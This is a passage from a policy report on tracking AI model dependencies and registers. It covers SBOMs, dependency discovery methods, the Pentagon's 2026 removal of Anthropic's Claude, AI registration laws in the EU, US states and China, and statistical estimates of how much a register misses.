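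Two of the general guidance's rules on keeping an SBOM also matter a good deal for AI. One concerns coverage, the share of a product's components that the SBOM lists. Under the 2021 version, an SBOM only had to list direct components. CISA now wants it to list all of them, including components of components, so that customers can conclude that a vulnerability doesn't affect a product if the vulnerable part isn't listed. That conclusion is only safe if the SBOM is complete, which a signature on it can't establish.

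The other rule requires an author who leaves a field empty to state whether the information is unknown or withheld. If the insurer's vendor withholds its model supplier's name, the insurer should assume that the withdrawal of any model could affect the search tool, until the vendor tells it otherwise.

### Models reached only through an API

An SBOM works best for components that come with the product. The search tool contains no copy of M, only code that sends requests to it. The vendor can still list M by name and producer, and put the outside API under data flow. But the vendor can't compute a hash without the model's file, so the G7 group advises entering "unknown". If the developer doesn't publish version numbers, the version is "unknown" too. The insurer then has only the vendor's statement as evidence that the tool uses M.

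A vendor can also switch from M to a rival model by changing one setting, without releasing a new version of the product. CISA wants a new SBOM for every new version, so the switch may not prompt one. CISA acknowledges that cloud software changes so often that a new SBOM each time might overwhelm both vendors and customers. A practical alternative is for the vendor to provide an up-to-date SBOM on request and promise notice before it changes models.

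None of the 50 elements is specifically for the account that pays for the model, the date when the developer will retire it, or the model that would replace it. The group discussed a field for how much a system can decide by itself, which would help to judge the damage from a compromised agent, but left it out. A company that depends on models through APIs can add its own fields, as in this entry for the claims agent:

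| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Model requested | Claims-1, exactly as the program names it |
| Parent model | M |
| Route | Platform B, claims department's account |
| API key | Key 14, used by this agent only |
| Owner | Head of claims software |
| If the model stops | Staff process claims by hand; backlog after one day |
| Replacement | Another developer's model, last tested on 12 November 2026 |
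| Retirement date | None announced; checked on 1 December 2026 |
| Evidence | Platform B's usage report for November |

### Six ways to find a dependency

Few organisations have such entries for every system, so they have to search. Each method has its own blind spots.

| Method | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Direct suppliers and resellers | Free services, downloaded open-weight models, models inside another supplier's product |
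| Supplier questionnaires | Models inside purchased products | Whatever the supplier doesn't know or has changed since answering |
| API keys and billing | Actual use of each model through the company's accounts | Vendors' and employees' own accounts; separate systems that share a key |
| Network logs | Traffic from the company's network to known AI services | Requests from a vendor's servers; models that run on the company's own machines |
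| Code scanning | Model names and AI libraries in the company's own code | Products whose code the company can't read; model names that a program looks up while running |
| Staff surveys | Personal accounts, informal uses, and the work that would stop | Uses that staff forget, don't recognise or prefer not to admit |

Contracts are easy to search, but an organisation can depend on a model without having a contract with its developer. When the Pentagon asked large contractors about their use of Anthropic's model Claude in February 2026, a spokesperson for Boeing's defence division said it had no active contracts with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Pentagon takes first step toward blacklisting Anthropic*. That may fully answer a question about contracts, but it wouldn't rule out Claude inside a product the division had bought from someone else.

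Questionnaires can reach those products, but the answers depend on the wording. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) found in July that some Pentagon offices asked contractors only to tick whether they used Anthropic's products on a contract, while others demanded a detailed written statement. A ticked "does not" might mean that the supplier searched its code and asked its own suppliers, or only that someone in the sales department didn't know of any such use. On a better form, suppliers would state which model each product uses, how the product accesses it, which contract the product is used for, and how they found this out.

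For systems that a company builds itself, billing is usually the best place to start because it shows real use. A provider's usage report typically lists requests by key and model, but if six programs share one key, they appear as a single user. If each system has its own key with a named owner, the monthly bill can serve as a list of dependent systems. Network logs are a useful check on this list, but a cloud platform may serve dozens of models from one address, so if the traffic is encrypted, the log shows only that a system contacted the platform.

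Code scanning finds systems that don't appear in bills or logs because they haven't run recently. It also finds old code that nobody uses, which would create ghost records if staff entered every match without checking. A search for "M" wouldn't find Claims-1, so the scan also needs the names of fine-tuned versions.

Of these methods, only surveys are likely to find use on private accounts and devices. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a US official who pays for Claude and uses it at home, where 20 minutes can replace four hours on government systems. Office work done that way would leave no trace in the employer's bills or logs. People may hide such use if they expect to lose the tool, so a survey should make clear what will happen to those who report it.

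An organisation can also turn a model off for ten minutes and see what breaks. This finds systems that every other method has missed, and it shows whether the replacement works. It isn't suitable for a hospital or a weapons system in use, and it finds only systems that need the model during those ten minutes.

### A scheduled retirement

AI developers regularly retire old models, which gives their customers a chance to test these records at low risk. On 30 June 2025, Anthropic gave customers 189 days' notice that it would retire Claude Opus 3, its most capable model in early 2024. Once the model was retired, a program still using it would have received errors unless its owner had asked to keep access.

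A customer with 12 API keys that had sent requests to Opus 3 could have handled the retirement like this:

1. list the keys from the provider's usage report and find each one's owner
2. look for further uses in code and ask vendors about their products
3. run each system's typical tasks on both the old and the new model and compare the results
4. switch the systems over, starting with the least important
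5. check that requests to the old model have fallen to zero

The usage report should go back as far as the provider allows. A 30-day report has only about a 33% chance of including a quarterly job and an 8% chance of including an annual one. The comparison of results has to happen before the retirement date, because the old model may be unavailable afterwards.

If nobody claims three of the 12 keys, the customer could disable them a month before the retirement date. If someone then complains, staff can turn that key back on and record its owner. The retirement would reveal the same owners, but by then the old model would be gone.

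Programs can also request a model by a general name, such as "latest", which the provider points to a newer model from time to time. These programs don't fail when the provider retires a model, but their results may change without anyone noticing. An entry should therefore record the exact name the program requests and whether that name refers to a fixed version.

### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

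The US Department of Defense gave itself about as much time to remove every Anthropic product. This is the largest public test so far of tracing the systems that depend on a model. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. After talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 27 February 2026 that the company was a supply-chain risk.

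The Pentagon couldn't find every use of Claude by checking its contracts with Anthropic. Claude was the first AI model approved for classified military networks, and it reached them through Anthropic's partnership with the software company Palantir. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which provides intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, also used prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Replacing Claude would therefore mean rebuilding parts of Maven.

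Two days before Hegseth's announcement, the Pentagon asked Boeing and Lockheed Martin to assess their reliance on Claude, and Axios reported that the Pentagon planned to ask all the major contractors. The Pentagon later ordered contractors to report their reliance and begin winding it down. According to internal memos, the deadlines then changed several times.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Deadline for removal |
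|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth announces a six-month phase-out | 27 August |
| 6 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, orders removal within 180 days | 2 September |
| 2 April | Davies signs a nearly identical memo, which restarts the 180 days | 29 September |
| 21 May | The Air Force issues its own order | |
| 9 July | The Air Force Research Laboratory tells contractors to report all use by 1 August | 1 September |
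| October | A spokesperson says that the department has stopped using Anthropic's products | |

The March memo covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, and required officials to deal with the most critical missions first, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. To do that, officials would need to know which systems used Claude and what each one was for. Only Davies could grant exemptions. To get one, a unit had to show that the work was critical to national security and that no viable alternative existed, and submit a plan for reducing the risk. Each exemption leaves a dependency in place, so it needs an entry in the inventory, preferably with an end date.

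Alper (2026) reported in *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* that contracting officers had 30 days to notify contractors, who then had to certify full compliance by the 180-day deadline. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Alper that most vendors would find it really hard to certify that they had removed Anthropic from their whole supply chain. He gave the example of open-source code that originally came from Anthropic. A program can contain such code without contacting Claude, so the code would not appear on a bill or in a network log.

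The order also had to reach companies further down the supply chain. In an April letter, *GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic* (2026), the defence manufacturer General Atomics told its suppliers to review the memo and their orders, comply as needed, and answer any later questions quickly. According to Mayer Brown (2026), a separate federal contract clause requires all subcontractors to check a government website for new supply-chain orders at least every three months. A company that relied on that check alone could lose half of a 180-day period before it learned of an order.

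Hegseth's announcement barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, but the Pentagon later limited the ban to work on defence contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). A contractor that had recorded only that it used Claude would have had to find out which contracts each use supported.

### What the missing list cost

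The Pentagon has not published what the search cost, but the dates give some idea of the delay. The Air Force Research Laboratory's July notice came 98 days after the April memo. A contractor that first heard from the laboratory then, and reported on the last permitted day, would have delivered its list on day 121 of 180, leaving 59 days before the Pentagon's deadline and 31 before the laboratory's own. Some contractors had heard earlier, and part of the delay was ordinary bureaucracy. But if the laboratory had known in April which contracts involved Claude, it could have written to those contractors at once.

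The laboratory allowed 23 days for the search, which was also short for a long supply chain. If suppliers take two weeks to reply, a contractor has time to hear from its direct suppliers, but not for those suppliers to question their own first. Breaking Defense noted that end users may not be able to tell whether an application relies on Anthropic, because software companies often subcontract to one another. Anthropic couldn't have supplied the full list either, since it didn't monitor how people used Claude on the government's secret clouds.

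A better list of dependent systems would have let officials start the longest certifications first, but it would not have prevented most of the other disruption. In March one Pentagon official told Reuters, in a report carried by Air Force Times, that staff were doing some of Claude's former tasks by hand in Microsoft Excel. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months, two to three times the 180 days allowed. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March that it would take more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran to other models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

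The removal took about eight months from Hegseth's announcement. That is faster than Saunders' estimate, but his was one contractor's estimate for certifying whole replacement systems. The October statement reported by MeriTalk doesn't establish whether every replacement was fully certified or whether some work had stopped.

Some staff had reasons to give incomplete answers. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that colleagues were "slow-rolling" the replacement of Claude because they were still using it to build workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay too, hoping for a settlement. A record needs checking against keys, bills and logs when it will be used to remove a product that the people filling it in want to keep.

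Contractors also had to consider that the ban might end. A California judge ruled for Anthropic in August on wider federal restrictions, but in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation. Anthropic could still appeal. A contractor that deletes an inventory entry when it removes Claude will have trouble restoring the system if the ban ends, so marking the entry as removed and keeping the old settings makes more sense.

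It is also unclear when the Pentagon stopped using Claude. Vincent writes that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, and that the Maven work had moved "months ago". But TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a summary in Polish, reported that several people told the BBC the Pentagon was still using Claude for research, analysis and intelligence in the week before the October statement. The BBC's sources also described Claude as part of Maven, where it helped to identify possible targets.

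Michael and the BBC's sources may have meant different things. Palantir could have made another model available in Maven, and moved most users to it, while some analysts kept their access to Claude. One of the accounts could also be wrong. A single field labelled "transitioned" can't show which explanation is right, so the Pentagon would need separate dates for when the replacement became available, when the users moved, when staff cancelled the old keys, and when someone checked the logs for remaining requests.

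Michael's 90% figure is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Nobody has published a count of the systems that used Claude, and a percentage of known systems leaves out those the search missed. If the Pentagon knew of 200 dependent systems and had moved 180, it would have reached 90%, but the true share would be 72% if there were another 50 that nobody had reported.

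## What the law requires developers and agencies to register

Most US federal agencies must publish a yearly list of their AI uses. The Department of Defense is exempt, so officials had no such list to start from when they set out to remove Claude. Developers of large models must also make filings in the EU, California and China, and will have to in New York from 1 January 2027. Governments mainly learn from these laws which companies, models and uses exist. None of the laws requires anyone to file a list of the copies of a model's weights, or of all the systems that depend on a model.

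### Large models in the EU

The EU AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* count a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. If training used more than 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must file more information.

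The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the higher threshold or learning that it will. Developers reserve chips well before a large training run, so the deadline will often fall before the model is finished. The notification must include the estimated compute and the method used to estimate it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

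Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the Act with this year's changes marked. Under the Act, a developer can argue in its notification to the Commission that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, using criteria that include whether the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users. The Commission must publish and update a list of models with systemic risk.

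These duties began on 2 August 2025, but developers of models that were already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The threshold applies to cumulative compute, so a developer can't stop counting when the main training run ends. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2025) includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data and for later fine-tuning. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for the main run, 1 × 10^24 to generate training data and 2 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning. The main run alone is below the threshold, but the total of 1.1 × 10^25 exceeds it. A developer that had logged its reinforcement learning as inference could easily miss this.

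The guidelines let developers estimate compute from the hardware or the model's architecture and accept an error of up to 30%. A developer who estimates 9 × 10^24 could therefore have exceeded the threshold, so it would be safer to notify.

Developers of general-purpose models also have to keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the Commission's AI Office or national authorities on request. It covers the model's architecture, number of weights, licence, methods of distribution, training data, training compute and energy use. Developers must give a shorter version to companies that build products on the model. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from both requirements if they also publish enough information about the model, unless it poses systemic risk.

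### The EU database of high-risk systems

The Act requires a separate database for finished AI systems with high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing students. The provider must register itself and the system before putting it on the market. Public authorities must also register their use of such a system. An entry includes the system's name, purpose and status, and the countries where it is available. The provider must keep the entry up to date.

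Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI. These amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The final text, from the Council of the EU (2026), sets a new date of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028, but the registration duty covers only the listed uses.

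The law's wording leaves some doubt about when registration starts. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems, but the registration duty is in Section 5, so read literally, the duty has applied since 2 August 2026. However, Section 1 contains the rules that make a system high-risk, so there seems to be nothing to register until those rules apply. Providers could prepare their entries now and ask their national authority which date it uses.

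If a system is already on the market when the rules start to apply, the rules cover it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private company could therefore lawfully keep selling an old high-risk system for years without it being in the database.

A provider can also decide that its system isn't high-risk even though it has a listed use, for example because it does only a narrow preparatory task. The Commission wanted to stop requiring these providers to register, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Lawmakers kept the requirement but removed two fields, one for the EU countries where the system is available and one for a summary of the provider's reasons. The register will show which exemption the provider used, but anyone who wants to know whether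 it was justified will have to ask a national authority to investigate.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Alston & Bird. New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The total includes operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

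All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days and to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours.

Developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year count as large and have further duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, review it every year, and publish any major change within 30 days. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, they must send the state a confidential summary of their assessments of the risks from using their own models internally. The two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with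 California*.

Unlike California, New York also requires large developers to register. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* bars them from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or it transfers ownership of a frontier model. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, and can fine a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to file.

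This will be a register of companies, because the statute doesn't require the disclosure statement to name any models. The office can ask for more information by regulation, and it could add each model's name and release date with little extra work, since developers already publish those in their transparency reports.

Under both state laws, the theft of a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so neither law requires a developer to report a theft as such an incident before anyone has been harmed. Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice must report serious security breaches involving their models, including the theft of weights, within five days.

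The frameworks may do more for weight inventories than the filings do. A large developer must describe how it protects unreleased weights, and New York can fine it up to $1 million for a first failure to follow its own framework and up to $3 million for each later one. A developer that promises in its framework to keep a register of copies is therefore legally bound to keep one. But this also gives cautious lawyers a reason to promise as little as possible.

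### The US reporting duty of 2023

The US government briefly imposed a much broader reporting duty. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing, or planning to develop, models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to report their training activities, their safety test results, who owned and possessed the model weights, and how they protected those weights.

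The order also covered owners of large clusters, whether or not they developed models. They had to report the existence, location and total computing power of any cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second. About 100,000 H100s would reach that threshold at 16-bit precision, and Colossus 2 would have about 15 times the threshold capacity.

In September 2024 BIS proposed to make the reports quarterly. Companies would have had to notify it of any qualifying training run or cluster they had or planned within six months, and then answer its questions within 30 days. A company that had reported but had nothing new to declare would have had to confirm this each quarter for nearly two years. This would have made it harder for a company to drop out of the records unnoticed.

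President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before BIS finalized the rule. Congress could pass a law restoring the duty to report clusters. Neither state law requires developers to report them, and the Chip Security Act would mainly cover exported chips.

### What the FRONTIER Act would add

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the main federal bill on frontier models in July 2026. It went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses the same threshold as the states, 10^26 operations. A developer counts as large if it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years.

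The spending test would cover some companies that New York's test does not. A developer that had earned $100 million and spent $3 billion would count as large under the bill but not under New York's RAISE Act. A developer with no revenue would meet neither test, however much it had spent.

Large developers would file a disclosure statement much like New York's, but they would file it every year with the Commerce Department. The department would publish a list of these developers. Each developer would also have to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it follows its own framework. The auditor would have access to records, staff and systems, so if a developer had committed in its framework to keeping a register of weight copies, the auditor could test that register.

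The bill would count any theft of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if nobody was hurt, and would give developers 72 hours to report it. This would fill a serious gap in the state laws, because a warning is most useful before the thief uses the model.

As introduced, the bill would have overridden the state laws on these subjects. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California and New York laws among the bill's targets, along with Illinois's SB 315. On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline that would generally let states enforce rules at least as protective as the federal ones, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) cites a Politico report that the revised outline would also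 require disclosures about AI systems that help to build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

### Federal agencies and their AI uses

An April 2025 memo from the White House budget office (M-25-21) requires most federal agencies to list their AI uses at least once a year, send the list to the budget office and publish a version of it. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022, the law behind these inventories, requires them for only five years, so the statutory duty will end in early 2028 unless Congress extends it.

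An entry in an agency's AI inventory describes a use, such as sorting benefit claims. An agency could have ten uses that rely on the same model, or one use that relies on three models. If a developer withdrew a model, the inventory would help officials decide whom to ask, but they would still have to search for the affected systems.

### China's filing system

China's rules apply to online services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, with no compute threshold. Regulators interpret this category broadly. Since March 2022, providers of such services that use recommendation algorithms have had to file with the Cyberspace Administration of China within 10 working days of launch. They must report changes within 10 working days and cancel the filing within 20 working days of closing the service. The duty to cancel is unusual among these laws and should reduce the number of records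 for services that no longer exist.

Rules for generative AI followed in August 2023. A company offering a generative AI service of this kind to the public in China must carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator, in practice through its local office before launch. The regulator publishes lists of the services that have completed the filing.

An app that only calls a model someone else has already filed goes through a simpler registration, but it must show users the model's name and filing number. Searching product pages for that number could therefore find many of the public apps that depend on the model. It wouldn't find companies' internal uses, which the rules don't cover.

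### The filings compared

| Law | Object registered | Threshold | Filer | First deadline | Update duty | Public or confidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, notification | Model with systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Developer | Two weeks after meeting the threshold or learning that it will | None for the notification; the Commission updates its list | List public, notification not |
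| EU AI Act, documentation | General-purpose model | 10^23 FLOP as a guide | Developer | By release; 2 August 2027 for models on the market before August 2025 | Continuous | Confidential; authorities get it on request |
| EU AI Act, database | High-risk system | Listed use | Provider; public authorities using it | Before release, probably from 2 December 2027 | Continuous | Mostly public; policing and migration entries restricted |
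| California SB 53 | Frontier model, risk framework | 10^26 operations; $500 million revenue for the framework | Developer | In force since 1 January 2026 | Report at each release; framework yearly; risk summary quarterly | Reports and framework public, summaries confidential |
| New York RAISE Act | As California, plus the company | As California; $500 million revenue to register | Developer | 1 January 2027 | As California; registration every two years or on change | As California; list of companies public |
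| US budget office memo | Agency's use of AI | None | Most federal agencies | In force | Yearly | Mostly public |
| China's filing rules | Algorithm or generative AI service | Possible influence on public opinion | Provider | Within 10 working days of launch; generative AI before launch | 10 working days after a change | Basic details public |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Frontier model and company | 10^26 operations; revenue and spending tests to register | Developer | Registration one year after enactment, or 90 days after qualifying if later | Registration yearly or on change | List of companies public, incident reports confidential |

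None of the current laws discussed here covers the location of chips inside a developer's own country. The EU's documentation includes each model's total compute, which helps in checking whether the model meets the threshold but doesn't show which cluster was used.

The strongest registration duty for model weights is in the EU's Code of Practice, which requires signatories to keep a secure internal registry. Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they protect their models adequately. Signatories don't have to file the registry, though the AI Office can request documents from developers and might ask to see it.

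A filed list of copies would soon be out of date and would be useful to thieves. A better rule would require developers to keep the list themselves and show it to an inspector within a day of a request.

Dependent systems would be easier to cover. The EU database has no field for the general-purpose model a system uses, so if a developer found a dangerous fault in its model, the Commission couldn't search the database for the high-risk systems built on it. Adding that field would make the search possible, though it would still miss every system that isn't high-risk.

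### One model under each law

The imaginary developer whose model used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in total has $2 billion in annual revenue and no larger model. On 1 February 2027 it approves the full training budget, so it knows that the model will exceed 10^25 FLOP. It releases the model in June and fine-tunes it in September, using another 5 × 10^23 FLOP.

In the EU, the notification is due by 15 February, more than three months before release. The technical documentation has to be ready by June. The Commission's guidelines treat a developer's own later work on a model as part of the same model's lifecycle, so in September the developer updates the documentation but doesn't notify again.

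The outcome could differ if another company did the fine-tuning. That company becomes responsible for the modified model if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Here, a third is about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, far more than the September job used. If the company had used 4 × 10^24 FLOP, it would have had to notify the Commission itself and meet all the duties for models with systemic risk.

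Outsiders who modify a model often don't know how much compute was used to train it. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that they can then use a fixed threshold, which for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The threshold is only a guide, and it measures effort more than danger. A fine-tuning job of 6 × 10^21 FLOP could remove a model's safety training and still be hundreds of times too small to require a filing.

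The developer files nothing about this model in California or New York because, even after fine-tuning, the total is 1.15 × 10^25 operations, less than an eighth of the states' threshold. The FRONTIER Act as introduced wouldn't cover the model, and the 2023 order wouldn't have covered it either.

If a US federal agency starts using the model, the agency adds the use to its next yearly inventory. If the developer offers the model to the public in China, it must complete a security assessment and a filing before launch, regardless of the model's compute. The developer would also have to check whether the September changes affect anything it had filed. If a customer builds a recruitment tool on the model and releases it in the EU in 2028, the customer has to register the tool but not the underlying model.

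A member of the public could learn from the Commission's list that the model exists. But if the developer had 845 copies of the weights, as in the earlier example, no filing would show where any of them were.

### Public or confidential registers

A public register lets people outside the government find mistakes. A former employee may notice that a model is missing, or a customer may notice that a "retired" system is still on sale. Companies that build on a model also need to know whether it poses systemic risk, since a large modification could make them subject to the same duties. The Council of the EU gave a similar reason for keeping self-assessed systems in the database, calling their registration crucial for market surveillance and public accountability.

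Publication matters most for companies that otherwise disclose little. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* gives the example of SSI, an AI company worth $32 billion whose website has about 320 words. The FRONTIER Act's public list could show that such a company was working at the frontier. But SSI would appear on it only if it had both a large enough model and more than $50 million in revenue.

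The case for confidentiality is stronger for information that would help an attacker or a competitor, such as the locations of clusters and weights. Exact figures for compute and data would show rivals how a developer trained its model. Companies may also describe incidents more frankly if their first account doesn't go straight to the press. New York exempts incident reports and internal risk summaries from its freedom of information law for similar reasons.

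But when a register is confidential, only a few officials can check it, and they may lack the staff or technical knowledge to notice an omission. The register also puts many companies' secrets in one place. New York's office must take reasonable precautions to protect reports on internal use, but it may share them with other government bodies, and each transfer creates another copy to protect.

A register could avoid much of this conflict by publishing the company, model name, release date, threshold met and date of the last update, while keeping locations, detailed compute records and incident reports confidential. Existing laws partly do this. In New York, a developer that redacts a published document must generally explain why and keep the full version for five years. The FRONTIER Act would also require developers to send the full version to the Commerce Department, so an official could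 judge whether the redaction was justified.

Some models may be too sensitive to name publicly. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer delay publishing its transparency report on a model released under confidentiality for security reasons, as long as the department received the report. That could apply to models on secret government clouds. The department could still publish the number of reports it was withholding, so readers would know the public list was incomplete without learning which models were missing.

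Developers could also publish a hash of each confidential filing on the day they submit it. The hash would reveal nothing useful about a long, detailed document. If a court or inspector later obtained the filing, they could check it against the published hash to confirm that nobody had rewritten it after an incident.

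## Measuring how much a register misses

Nobody can tell how complete a register is from the register alone, because it doesn't show which items were left out. Estimating how much is missing requires a second list of the same kinds of items, compiled in a different way.

### The two-list estimate

Suppose a company's register names 120 AI systems. A search of its network logs finds 90, and 60 of those are also in the register. If the 90 are typical of all the company's systems, the register contains about two-thirds of everything:

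estimated total = first list × second list ÷ systems on both = 120 × 90 ÷ 60 = 180

coverage = 120 ÷ 180 = 67%

The two lists together name 150 different systems (120 + 90 − 60), so about 30 are on neither. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many of the next catch are already marked.

With lists of this size, the true total could be anywhere from about 160 to 200 even if chance is the only source of error, so the register's coverage could be anywhere from 60% to 75%. Estimates from short lists are much less precise. If the register had 12 systems, the search found 9 and 6 were on both, the estimate would be 18, but one more match would lower it to 15 and one fewer would raise it to 22.

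Adding ghost records to the register doesn't raise the coverage figure. If 20 of the 120 entries were ghost records, the estimated total would fall to 150 (100 × 90 ÷ 60), but coverage would still be 67% (100 of 150 real systems). Poor matching does more harm. If 10 of the 60 shared systems go unmatched because the register and the logs use different names for them, the estimated total rises to 216 and coverage falls to 56%. Someone should therefore check the unmatched entries by hand before calculating the estimate. Both lists also have to cover the same departments and dates.

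### Lists that miss the same systems

The formula assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that a system on one list is no more likely than any other system to be on the second. This is often untrue because large, busy systems are easy to find by any method. In the next example, the register and the log search each list as many systems as before, but both are better at finding large systems.

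| | True number | In register | In logs | On both | Two-list estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large systems | 100 | 90 | 80 | 72 | 100 |
| Small systems | 100 | 30 | 10 | 3 | 100 |
| All systems | 200 | 120 | 90 | 75 | 144 |

Someone who used only the bottom row would conclude that the register covers 83% of the company's systems, when it covers 60%. They would also expect 9 systems to be on neither list, but there are 65. Estimating large and small systems separately gives the right answer here, but the estimate for small systems depends on just three matches. It would have been 150 with two matches and 75 with four.

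Splitting the lists doesn't help with systems that neither method can find, such as a purchased tool that sends its requests from the vendor's servers and that staff don't recognise as AI. If the company with an estimated 180 systems also had 100 such systems, the true total would be 280 and the register's coverage 43%. When two lists are likely to miss the same systems, it's safer to treat the estimated total as a minimum.

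Coverage can also look worse than it is if staff search the logs mainly for systems they don't already know about, because that shrinks the overlap with the register. The people searching shouldn't see the register until they have finished.

A third list, such as the systems named in the company's bills, helps test the assumption that the lists are independent. Each of the three pairs of lists gives its own estimate. If the estimates range from 150 to 240, at least some of the lists probably depend on each other. Similar estimates are reassuring, but all three lists could still miss the same systems.

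Comparing prosecutors' chip-smuggling cases with journalists' cases would underestimate how much smuggling goes undiscovered. Journalists write about prosecutions, so the overlap between the two sets of cases would be large.

### Measuring the entries themselves

Coverage describes what is missing from a register. Three simpler measures describe the condition of the entries it has.

| Measure | Example, for a register of 120 systems | What can make it misleading |
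|---|---|---|
| Share of entries confirmed on a spot check | Staff pick 40 at random and confirm 34, or 85% | Checkers accept the owner's word without looking at the system |
| Median age since last confirmation | Someone has confirmed half the entries within the past 70 days | One person confirms every entry with a single click |
| Share with a named owner who responds | 84 owners reply within a week, or 70% | A shared mailbox sends automatic replies |

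The spot check in this example has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. The median age doesn't show how old the older half of the entries are, and some might be three years out of date, so it helps to also report the age of the oldest tenth.

A register with ten perfect entries could score full marks on all three measures and still omit 170 systems. Anyone publishing these scores should publish a coverage estimate alongside them, or state that nobody has made one.

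### Data centres in the EU

The EU's energy register for data centres isn't specific to AI, but it is a useful test because reviewers have compared it with outside lists. Sites with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment have had to report their energy and water use since 2024. In the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), consultants found that 770 of an estimated 2,199 sites (35%) had reported in the first round. Six of the 27 member states supplied no usable data.

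The figure of 2,199 sites is a weak basis for comparison. It comes largely from a directory that operators join voluntarily, so it omits some sites, and it includes others that are too small to have to report. Of the 770 sites in the register, only 608 gave a capacity above 500 kilowatts. If half of the 2,199 were that large, the register would cover 55% of the sites that have to report. The consultants also put the number of data centres in Germany at 529 in a sample table and 456 in their results, so coverage there would be either 63% or 73%.

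They then checked whether the reported figures were plausible, and judged 77% of the reporting sites reliable. Combined with the coverage figure, this means about 27% of the estimated sites had a reliable record. Pass rates differed widely between checks. About 99% of sites passed a test that the computing equipment used no more energy than the whole building, but only 69% passed a test of full-load hours, the time a site would need at full power to use the energy it reported. Some of the sites that failed had reported figures that implied more than 8,760 hours, the number of hours in a year.

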